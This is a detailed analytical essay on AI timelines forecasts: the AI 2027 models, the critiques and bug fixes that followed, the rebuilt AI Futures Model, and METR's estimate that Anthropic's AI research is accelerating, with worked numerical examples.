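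*AI 2027 is a bet against Amdahl's law* criticises these multipliers by arguing, as Thorstad also did, that the steps nobody can speed up limit the whole process. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that an AI with much better judgement could choose more valuable experiments. They suppose that carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time, and argue that better choices could more than double the pace of research even if that half got no faster. This is a fair answer to the simplest version of the objection, but it depends on how far better choices can replace more experiments, which nobody has measured. Some of the disagreement was about definitions. One commenter was startled that an AI had to beat humans at basically everything except vision to count as a superhuman AI researcher.

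### Doublings that get shorter

Critics objected most to the time-horizon model's assumption about how the horizon's doubling time would change before AI speeds up research. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic gave these outcomes 50%, 40% and 10%.

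If the first doubling takes one unit of time and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doublings take 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 units in total. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite at that point, whatever its starting value. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, this takes 45 months, which is around the end of 2028. The curve is a case of the growth equation with exponent φ, where φ is about 1.15.

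Suppose the target is a work-month of 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour work-year. Getting there from 15 minutes means growing 668-fold, or 9.4 doublings. In general, *n* shrinking doublings take 10 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) times as long as the first one:

| Start and target | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes to 167 hours | 9.4 (42 months) | 6.3 (28 months) |
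| 1.5 minutes to 167 hours | 12.7 (57 months) | 7.4 (33 months) |
| 15 minutes to 10 work-years | 16.3 (73 months) | 8.2 (37 months) |
| Any start to infinity | Never | 10 (45 months) |

The figures outside the brackets are multiples of the first doubling time. Starting ten times lower adds 15 months on the exponential curve but only 5 on the other curve.

The shape of the curve also affects how much the forecasters' other disagreements matter. Lifland's required horizon was about 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, which adds 28 months to the wait if the doubling time is constant but less than 8 if it shrinks.

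### titotal's critique and the replies

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines models, based on reading and running the code. thezvi reported in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that people generally agreed the critique was high quality. The forecasters replied briefly at first and later at length, in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They paid titotal $500 for identifying mistakes but rejected most of the criticisms.

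Lifland and Jurkovic gave two arguments for a curve in which each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. The first was that the doubling time METR measured was 3.5 months in 2024–2025, compared with 7 months over 2019–2025. titotal answered that this could equally be a one-off gain or a new, faster exponential. The second was that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks takes less new skill than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this for AI, which learns from examples, because there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. Neither argument justifies the specific figure of 10%. titotal later added that on this curve the horizon would grow from 1,000 work-years to 10,000 in about five weeks, too short a time for computing power, data or staff to change much.

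The forecasters had made another argument in a footnote, that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this supports the opposite conclusion. If older models were released longer after training, the true intervals between models were longer than the intervals between their release dates, so progress was slower. The forecasters withdrew the argument.

They also conceded that their reasoning had been underdeveloped, but concluded that they should have given the shrinking curve more than 45%. An AI that beats humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. They added that long tasks depend on shared skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so progress on some long tasks should carry over to others.

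The argument from infinity depends on METR's way of measuring tasks by how long humans take. If length meant the number of steps, some tasks might always be too long for AI. Even with METR's measure, the argument implies only that the curve must bend upwards eventually, which could be after AI has become a superhuman coder. The argument also doesn't support a reduction of 10% in particular. Lifland later estimated how hard each doubling would be, without checking what his estimates implied for the curve. They suggested that the curve was too steep at short horizons compared with long ones. The forecasters kept the curve in their next model, with a central estimate of 8% for the reduction.

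titotal tested the model against past data by running it backwards from 2025. With central settings, the curve with shrinking doubling times fitted METR's earlier measurements badly. The model also implied that AI had multiplied the pace of algorithmic research by about 0.6 in 2022. This multiplier compares research with and without AI, so it should not have been below 1. The forecasters blamed a bug. After they fixed it, the multiplier looked reasonable and the curve with shrinking doubling times fitted much better, though the exponential fitted worse. They admitted that the good fit was partly luck, since they had not run this test before publishing.

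Even a good fit to the data would not have shown which curve is right. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's eleven data points, and both matched about equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. The forecasters agreed that many curves fit the past data.

A Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, though the median moved to 2035. titotal took this as a sign that the curve was unsuitable. The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is.

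If the horizon starts at 1.5 minutes, their correction lengthens the first doubling from 4.5 months to 6.4. The horizon then takes 19 months to reach 15 minutes and another 28 to reach 167 hours, or 47 months in all. If the user changes only the starting horizon, the code gives 33 months. The reply therefore answers the objection for a user who changes both inputs, but the program does not adjust the first doubling time when the starting horizon changes.

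**Errors in the code.** The code miscalculated how the multiplier rises on the way to a superhuman coder. If the multiplier starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5, the *gain* from AI rises from 0.1 to 7.5. Lifland had meant to interpolate this gain, which gives a multiplier of 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier and gave 3.06. Since the model attributes half of AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power, overall progress at that point was twice the 2024 pace instead of 1.4 times. Correcting the error moved the median date of a superhuman coder about nine months later.

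titotal also found that the simulation never used the curve that Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted to RE-Bench scores. That curve predicted top human scores in 2026, but the forecasters had typed in their own ranges, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. They replied that the write-up listed those ranges and that the curve had informed them. They still clarified the text, and agreed that the RE-Bench stage had little point. They continued to defend making judgemental adjustments to a fitted trend, which titotal considered a misleading use of data.

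The label "exponential" on some of the runs was also misleading. In every run, AI speeds up research, so the horizon in those runs grows faster than exponentially in calendar time. The forecasters added a note saying that the label describes the trend before this speedup is included.

The AI 2027 website published a graph with a rising curve beside METR's data and a caption saying that each doubling got 15% easier, not 10%. As new AI systems came out, the team shared versions of the graph and described the new results as consistent with their prediction. titotal showed that the models had not produced the curve. The graph also gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15.

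The forecasters said that they should have used a run from the model or labelled the curve clearly, and they corrected the website. They later discovered that another bug had kept the curve from following its own 15% rule. But they denied that the curve had exaggerated their case. It rose faster during 2025 than a typical run of the model, so new results that matched the curve would have been ahead of the model.

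### Bugs, structure and numbers

Lifland had already revised both models in May 2025, after suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson, who also received $500. The original time-horizon model handled diminishing returns to research poorly. The revised one assumes, as Davidson's model does, that each doubling of total research effort brings the same amount of progress. This structural change alone made Lifland's median 13 months later, the largest single correction to the time-horizon model.

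| Version of Lifland's time-horizon model | Median date of a superhuman coder |
| --- | --- |
| April 2025 | August 2027 |
| With the May 2025 revisions | February 2029 |
| With the multiplier bug also fixed | November 2029 |

The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecast date moved by more than two years, but the list of revisions did not include the 4.5-month doubling time or the 10-year requirement.

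Disagreements about numbers affected the forecasts at least as much. FutureSearch and Jurkovic used the same benchmarks-and-gaps model and got medians five years apart. Critics could not have shown that either had made an error, because the gaps concern AI systems that did not yet exist.

Publishing the code made some of the problems much easier to find. According to the write-up, the pace of progress rises exponentially from its starting value to its final one. This accurately described the faulty code, so someone who read only the text would have had no reason to suspect a bug. titotal noticed the impossible values for 2022 only by running the calculation backwards. Searching the code also showed that the simulation did not use the RE-Bench curve and that the website's graph came from somewhere else. Other problems could be found without the code, since the date at which the horizon becomes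 infinite follows from one sentence in the write-up, and anyone could dispute the sizes of the gaps after reading the tables.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both timelines models that December. It predicted the full automation of coding about three to five years later than they did, largely because it assumes that AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated.

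## The rebuilt model of coding, experiments and research taste

The AI Futures Model treats a company's software research as a supply of experiments, which coders build and chips run. The value of each experiment depends on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from their results. AI can improve both coding and taste, but at different times and by different amounts. The April 2025 models combined all of AI's help into a single multiplier.

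### From better AI to better software

The model measures AI ability by effective compute, *E* = *C* × *S*, where *C* is training compute and *S* is software efficiency. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of *E*, and the curve levels off at 105% by default. If it levelled off at exactly 100%, people would always be better at some essential piece of coding.

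On any one task, human and AI labour add up. The model then combines the tasks with the formula used for compute bottlenecks, setting ρ to −2, so doing more of one task makes up for very little of another. It also takes roughly the square root of the total, because coders who work in parallel duplicate and wait for each other's work. The result, *L*, combines with computing power for experiments, *K*, in the same formula to give the number of experiments, *X*. Here the median ρ is −0.155, which is inside Davidson's range. The model applies diminishing returns to *K* as well, raising computing power to the power 0.65. Research taste, *T*, multiplies the number of experiments, and the product goes into the research equation:

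d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1 − β) × *T* × *X*

Better software raises *E*, which improves AI's coding and taste, and the cycle repeats.

A worked example shows how little of a gain in coding reaches the last equation. Suppose that AI does its share of coding tasks instantly, people move to the tasks that remain, computing power stays fixed, and labour and computing power have equal weights:

| Share of coding tasks automated | Coding labour | After the square root | Experiments |
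| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 32 times | 5.6 times | 2.2 times |
| 99% | 1,000 times | 32 times | 4.5 times |

With these weights, even unlimited coding labour could raise the number of experiments only 88-fold. The developers are very unsure of this ceiling and give it a 90% range of 2 to 201. At the bottom of that range, automating all coding would only double the pace of research.

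METR (2026) used a similar formula for a single researcher. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI multiplies the amount of code by eight but helps with nothing else, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

Taste, *T*, has no such ceiling. Doubling it doubles research effort whatever the value of ρ, because better choices make every experiment more valuable without using more chips.

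### From Automated Coder to superintelligence

The same equations apply throughout, but different parts of them matter at each stage. The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. To qualify, the AI must be able to do as much coding alone, using 5% of the company's computing power, as the staff could do without AI. This milestone is easier to reach than the April models' superhuman coder, which also had to be 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

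The original model extended the trend in METR's time horizons to find the effective compute needed for this. Kokotajlo's central requirement was an 80% success rate on tasks that take people three years, while Lifland's was the same rate on tasks that take them over a century. The model then fitted the automation curve to reach 100% at that level of effective compute and to match an estimate of how much AI helps coders today.

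In the second stage, AI's research taste rises to the level of the best human researcher, making it a Superhuman AI Researcher, and the company no longer needs human researchers either. The model puts the best researcher in a thousand at 3.7 times the taste of the median one. It assumes that each standard deviation of skill raises taste by the same percentage, which works out to 53%. AI replaces the researchers it surpasses, and the company's taste is the average after those replacements, so it rises slowly at first. An average probably understates the best researchers' contribution, since they often choose directions for everyone else.

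The third stage leads to superintelligence. The model defines this as an AI whose advantage over the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice the best humans' advantage over the median professional. If research taste keeps rising by the same percentage with each standard deviation, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would have about 45 times that researcher's taste. The only evidence for this rule is a survey of twelve people, whose answers suggested that the percentage is roughly constant within the human range. The model caps taste, but progress well beyond the best humans still depends on extrapolating from that range.

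### Acceleration through taste alone

Once AI does all the research, extra coding labour adds less and less because chips limit the number of experiments. The developers therefore ask whether better taste could keep research accelerating by itself, with no extra coding or chips. Let *m* be the number of times AI's taste doubles when effective compute doubles once. With training compute fixed, *T* is proportional to *S*^*m*, and the research equation becomes

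d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1 + *m* − β)

up to a constant. Growth accelerates if *m* exceeds β, in other words if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. This is the condition that *r* must exceed 1, with *m* in the place of λ.

Lifland's median values in December 2025 were 0.248 for *m* and 0.315 for β, which together fall just below the threshold. At these values, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 5% longer than the last. Research speed doubles only after software efficiency improves about 16-fold, so each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. In the AI 2027 takeoff model, each doubling of research speed took about 30% less time than the last.

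If the first doubling of research speed takes six months, the first five doublings take 45 months in total when each is 20% longer than the last, and 17 months when each is 30% shorter. The doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as quickly as in the older model.

Many of the other 62% of simulations still reach superintelligence quickly without this kind of acceleration. The condition holds the supply of chips fixed, but in the full model it keeps growing. With Lifland's settings, the median time from Automated Coder to superintelligence was about five years. His own forecast was two years and Kokotajlo's was one and a half. Their forecasts are shorter partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

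New evidence about taste came in August 2026 from an evaluation by P-Zero Research. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported its preliminary finding that Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-taste tasks whose answers can be checked. Lifland raised two estimates in response, one for how quickly AI's taste improves and one for how far the best researcher is above the median. Since *m* is proportional to the first and to the logarithm of the second, it is possible to work out roughly what the estimates imply if β stays at 0.315 and nothing else changes:

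| Estimates | Rate at which taste improves | Best researcher relative to median | *m* | Each doubling of research speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland, before | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 20% longer |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 | 7% longer |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 0.38 | 11% shorter |

All three forecasters accept the same equations, and their estimates of these two numbers are close, but they end up on different sides of the threshold. Tests of research taste are therefore among the most useful measurements for this model, although AI's taste may improve fastest on tasks with checkable answers.

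### Why the date moved by five years

With Lifland's median parameters, the April 2025 time-horizon model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model predicted one in December 2031. The developers divided the difference roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
| --- | --- |
| Weaker effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
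| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments added as an input | 1 year |

The five years apply to the April model's curve with shrinking doubling times. The model's exponential version had predicted September 2028, so the gap for that version is three and a quarter years.

The developers wrote that improvements to their modelling had changed their views more than new evidence had. The breakdown supports this, since slower-than-expected growth in time horizons at an 80% success rate accounts for only 0.6 of the five years. Most of the rest came from reasoning that had been available in April 2025.

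Critics had already prompted much of that reasoning. The largest item covers diminishing returns to research and the faulty interpolation of AI's help, and critics had led the forecasters to correct both in the older model. Fixing the bug accounts for only half of the reduction in AI's estimated help, and the other half comes from replacing an interpolation method that was too optimistic even when the code ran correctly.

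The adjustment for slower input growth is disputable, because some technologies have kept to a steady trend over time even as investment in them varied. A 2013 study of 62 technologies by Béla Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than the date did. This modestly supports lowering the trend when input growth slows.

The forecasters' views changed less than the model did. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the forecasters' median dates for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. Lifland had already allowed for mistakes in the older models, so his forecast changed less when they were found.

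Several newspapers reported a larger change. They compared 2027, the *most likely* year in the old forecasts, with the date the new model gives when every parameter is at its median. Some also attributed the new date to Kokotajlo, although the website was showing Lifland's settings. Even the median of many simulations can differ from a single run at median settings, so comparing different statistics doesn't show whether anybody changed their mind.

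### The curve that still decides the date

The new model kept the old one's most disputed assumption, that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. Assuming a constant doubling time instead, with Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, delayed the Automated Coder's predicted arrival by five years, to 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this parameter alone can move the date from 2028 to 2049, and argues that time horizons are too poorly defined to determine the parameter's value. For example, it is unclear how much feedback from a manager an AI should receive during a project that takes people three years.

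The same parameter also affects takeoff, even though the model uses time horizons only to set the threshold for an Automated Coder. On the website, making every doubling take the same time, instead of 10% less than the one before, raised the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence from 2.7 years to over four. This seems to be because the Automated Coder arrives later. Two different changes that each delayed it to around the beginning of 2040 gave the same takeoff of four years and two months. In the model, computing power grows more slowly by then, so research accelerates less.

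METR's alternative has 8 parameters instead of 33. It leaves out time horizons and research taste, and it assumes that AI never automates all research tasks. Even so, AI reaches 99% automation of AI research in late 2032 in the median simulation, and in most simulations research output in 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times higher. The model is about timelines rather than takeoff, but its results suggest that very large effects do not require full automation or superhuman taste.

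METR concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. The agreement between the models is limited evidence for this, because METR's inputs are educated guesses drawn partly from other timelines models. Leaving out time horizons also means that METR has to estimate another poorly known number, the improvement in effective compute that raises automation from 50% to 73%. Its estimates range from about 4-fold to 67-fold.

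### Faster doublings and a lower threshold

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts using new measurements. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives three main reasons for earlier dates: METR had released an improved version of its time-horizon data, recent models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024, and coding agents had become much more useful.

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
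| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubling time of the horizon, before | 5.5 months | 5.5 months |
| Doubling time of the horizon, after | 4 months | 4.5 months |
| Median date of an Automated Coder, before | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Median date of an Automated Coder, after | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

Kokotajlo also reduced the required time horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Dividing the requirement by three removes 1.6 doublings, which is about six months at his new doubling time, and less if successive doublings get faster. The faster trend therefore probably explains more of his 18-month change than the lower requirement does. It is also better supported, since the lower requirement is based on one person's impression of a model.

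### Coding uplift and revenue

By August, Lifland and his co-authors wanted a threshold that did not depend on time horizons, so they added two other ways to set it, one based on coding uplift and the other on company revenue. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1, which is the gain in speed.

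Their simple version has three parameters. Kokotajlo's estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for (uplift − 1), and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The quantity therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

5 × log₂(19/1) = 5 × 4.25 = 21 months

Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028. Other values for each input change the answer as follows:

| Inputs | Months to an Automated Coder |
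| --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 44 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 25 |

The required uplift matters least here. The full model's median for it is 32, and using that figure adds only four months. By comparison, the forecasters had disagreed about whether the required time horizon was years or more than a century.

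The present uplift is much harder to estimate. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees' own estimates averaged 4. Kokotajlo treated the study's lower figure as roughly a minimum and settled on 2.

The doubling time comes mainly from employee surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Over that period, (uplift − 1) grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was unusually far ahead of the trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, deferring to other researchers who thought growth was slower.

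The forecasters argue that employees' exaggeration would not distort the doubling time unless the exaggeration had increased. That is true if employees exaggerate AI's help by a constant factor. But if they overstated their total productivity by 20% in both surveys, the true uplifts would be 1.04 and 3.3, and the help would have grown 56-fold instead of 12-fold. The surveys also used different samples and averages. The earlier figure is a median among thirty heavy users of Anthropic's coding agent, and the later one is a geometric mean.

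A reader raised the more basic objection that a large speed-up for human coders doesn't mean AI can work without them. Under the model's own formula, if AI did 86% of coding tasks instantly and could not do the rest, coders would be 20 times as productive, but a company that dismissed them would get no working software. The full model avoids this problem by calculating when AI can do every task. It fits the automation curve to the present uplift and its growth rate, then derives the threshold from the curve. The result therefore depends on whether the last tasks are much harder than the earlier ones, and today's uplift is only indirect evidence of that.

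The revenue method extends the relationship between a leading AI company's annual revenue and its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point gain, which took about a year at the August 2026 rate of progress. The forecasters expected revenue growth to slow soon and used a current growth rate of five to seven times a year. They then guessed how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and the share of its chips a company uses to serve customers. The forecasters gave the most weight to uplift.

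### Whether three methods are three pieces of evidence

All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date. He had guessed the parameters without calculating the results, and the agreement made him slightly more confident. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have unknowingly chosen estimates that confirmed their existing views. Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters.

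The methods have much in common besides the person who chose the numbers. In the full model, the methods set only the threshold for an Automated Coder, while the same equations and projections determine how quickly effective compute approaches it, so all three dates become later if chip supply grows more slowly than the model assumes. The data also overlap, because a coding agent that can complete longer tasks will usually save engineers more time and bring in more revenue. A temporary burst of progress would therefore raise all three trends.

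Their most independent parts are the guesses about the threshold. An uplift of 20, a one-year time horizon and a certain level of revenue are different descriptions of the same event, and they could easily have implied dates many years apart. The agreement between the dates shows that Kokotajlo's guesses are consistent with one another, but not that the trends will continue.

The forecasters differed from each other far more than Kokotajlo's three methods did. These were their final forecasts for an Automated Coder in August 2026, assuming that nobody deliberately slows progress:

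| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that even Kokotajlo's version of the model had assigned a probability of less than 4% to the acceleration that METR's findings implied.

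### The time it takes to train a model

The August version also corrected how software improvements reach the AI that does the research. In the original equations, a better algorithm immediately raised effective compute and made every AI researcher more capable. In practice, a company usually has to train a new model to benefit from a better algorithm. Roodman had found the same unrealistic assumption in his growth equations, where innovations spread instantly.

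The training delay matters most when progress is fastest. Suppose each generation of AI needs half as much research time as the one before, starting with four months. Ten generations then take eight months. If each also needs a month of training, and research waits for it to finish, the ten take 18 months and no generation takes less than a month. In practice, research would continue during training, but at the speed the older model allows.

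The new version therefore simulates the leading company's training runs explicitly, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very short takeoffs less likely. The developers also corrected an error that had made the model predict an Automated Coder too early. They had treated the current pace of progress as the pace people would have achieved without AI, so as AI began to contribute, the model partly counted its help twice.

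Because the model left out training time, Halstead thought it might also lack other steps that cannot be rushed, and gave a 25% chance that one of them would make takeoff last at least six months. Halstead also capped the length of takeoff at random values, as low as two years in some simulations, because AI might speed up chip production. Both numbers are guesses about factors the equations leave out.

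## Checking the models against what happened

Most of the dates these models predict are still in the future, so nobody can score them yet. One way to test a model in the meantime is to check its intermediate predictions, as Roodman did when he compared his growth curve with each new figure for world output. Another is to check what probability the model gave a new measurement before anyone took it.

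If a model gave a low probability to something that happened, that counts against the model only if some alternative gave a higher one. Suppose a person trusts two models equally, and something happens that one model gave a 4% chance and the other a 20% chance. By Bayes' rule, trust in the first model should fall from 50% to 17%. If the other model had given 5%, trust in the first should fall only to 44%.

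### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 contains many dated predictions, partly so that its writers could grade them later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the 2025 predictions with what happened and gave each quantity a pace, where 100% means it moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 50% means half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 65%.

The individual results varied widely. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what was predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, compared with June in the scenario.

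The time-horizon result depends on which AI 2027 curve it is compared with. Progress was 104% as fast as in a central run of the April 2025 model, but only 66% as fast as in the faulty curve on the website. The averaging method also matters. Averages over categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%, while individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the averages over categories.

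By August, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%. More data had come in, but the August grade also covers different predictions from the earlier one. It leaves out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which include the bad miss on SWE-bench, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had been mostly on pace. The largest remaining error was in a survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI. The measure had not moved at all, and the graders wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey.

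Revenue can also mislead as a sign of acceleration. The writer Benjamin Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But he points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, combined revenue grows faster even if neither company's growth rate increases.

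A pace converts easily into a date. The scenario puts full coding automation at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, so the wait is 21 months divided by the pace:

| Pace | Months from April 2025 | Full coding automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 35 | March 2028 |
| 65% | 32 | December 2027 |
| 75% | 28 | August 2027 |
| 90% | 23 | March 2027 |

This assumes that the pace stays the same. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, so they moved the start of takeoff at the 65% pace from late 2027 to mid-2028. The grades also come from the part of the scenario before AI does most of the research, so they test the scenario's early pace but hardly test the feedback loop that leads to superintelligence.

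The scenario's political predictions were less accurate than its technological ones. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026. The graders thought this had not happened, although the predicted six-month lag of Chinese models was close to the actual seven months. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) describes the same pattern in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo.

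### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The feedback loop is easiest to observe inside an AI company, but companies' own reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

METR then examined Anthropic's data directly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and required the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*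 (2026) quotes METR as stating that Anthropic also shared scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Analysis | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
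| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

The main estimate is a rise from about 15 points a year to about 29, according to a chart in the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026). METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration is an artifact, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

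METR guessed that AI accounts for 80% of the *current* acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". The speed-up therefore comes mostly from AI helping people, which is the stage that models of gradual automation describe.

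Outsiders can check little of this because of Anthropic's redactions. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the missing material. The 80% figure is harder to assess than the 1.9 figure because the public can't see the reasons for it or how strong the alternatives are.

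Anthropic's own figures support the same conclusion. In a document made public in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the document. A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. All these estimates use Anthropic's data, so they do not independently confirm each other.

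### A result with a probability below 4%

Lifland and colleagues read METR's report as implying that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its old pace. Simple arithmetic gives about the same figure. The main estimate is 1.9 times the old pace, and 80% of that 0.9 increase is 0.72, which gives 1.72. The same calculation gives 1.3 for the all-developer figure of 1.4 and less than 1.1 for the lowest of the alternative analyses.

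In Kokotajlo's August version of the AI Futures Model, the most aggressive of the forecasters' versions, a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. Other forecasters had also expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

In August, Lifland and colleagues put progress at 70–90% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. In November, they calculated that a 1.7-fold speed-up in progress from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. The August figure averages many quantities, such as revenue and benchmark scores, whereas the November comparison uses only AI's effect on the pace of progress. In August, that effect had been much further behind schedule than the other quantities.

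They considered whether different parameters or different equations could explain the miss, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. The model's equations do narrow the possibilities. If software normally supplies half of all progress and training compute grows as before, overall progress can be 1.7 times as fast as normal only if software improves 2.4 times as fast. In the earlier example of coding automation, automating coding alone produces that software speedup only once AI does about 92% of coding tasks instantly.

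So AI may have automated more coding than the forecasters thought, it may already be improving the choice of experiments, or extra labour may matter more than the model assumes. The 1.7 may instead be too high, for example because Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, as Tadepalli argues.

The August model's starting point may also have been out of date. It assumed that the Epoch index was growing by 15 points a year, which is close to Anthropic's pace on its own index *before* October 2025.

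### Filtering the simulations

Lifland and colleagues kept the model's equations and parameter distributions but discarded every simulation that did not match METR's finding, rather than rebuilding the model at once.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose a model has produced seven simulations, and in each one the gain from AI (the speed-up minus 1) grows exponentially through the values shown for May and November 2026:

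| Simulation | Speed-up, May 2026 | Speed-up, November 2026 | Speed-up reaches 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.05 | 1.7 | May 2027 |
| B | 1.1 | 1.7 | July 2027 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.7 | November 2027 |
| D | 1.2 | 1.4 | February 2029 |
| E | 1.1 | 1.2 | August 2029 |
| F | 1.05 | 1.1 | February 2030 |
| G | 1.02 | 1.04 | October 2030 |

The median date for a tenfold speed-up is February 2029. If METR finds a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026, only A, B and C fit, and the median becomes July 2027. If there is also evidence that the speed-up was already 1.2 in May, only C fits, and the median becomes November 2027. The date moves later even though 1.2 is higher than the May figure in A and B, because a speed-up that started higher and reached the same level must have grown more slowly.

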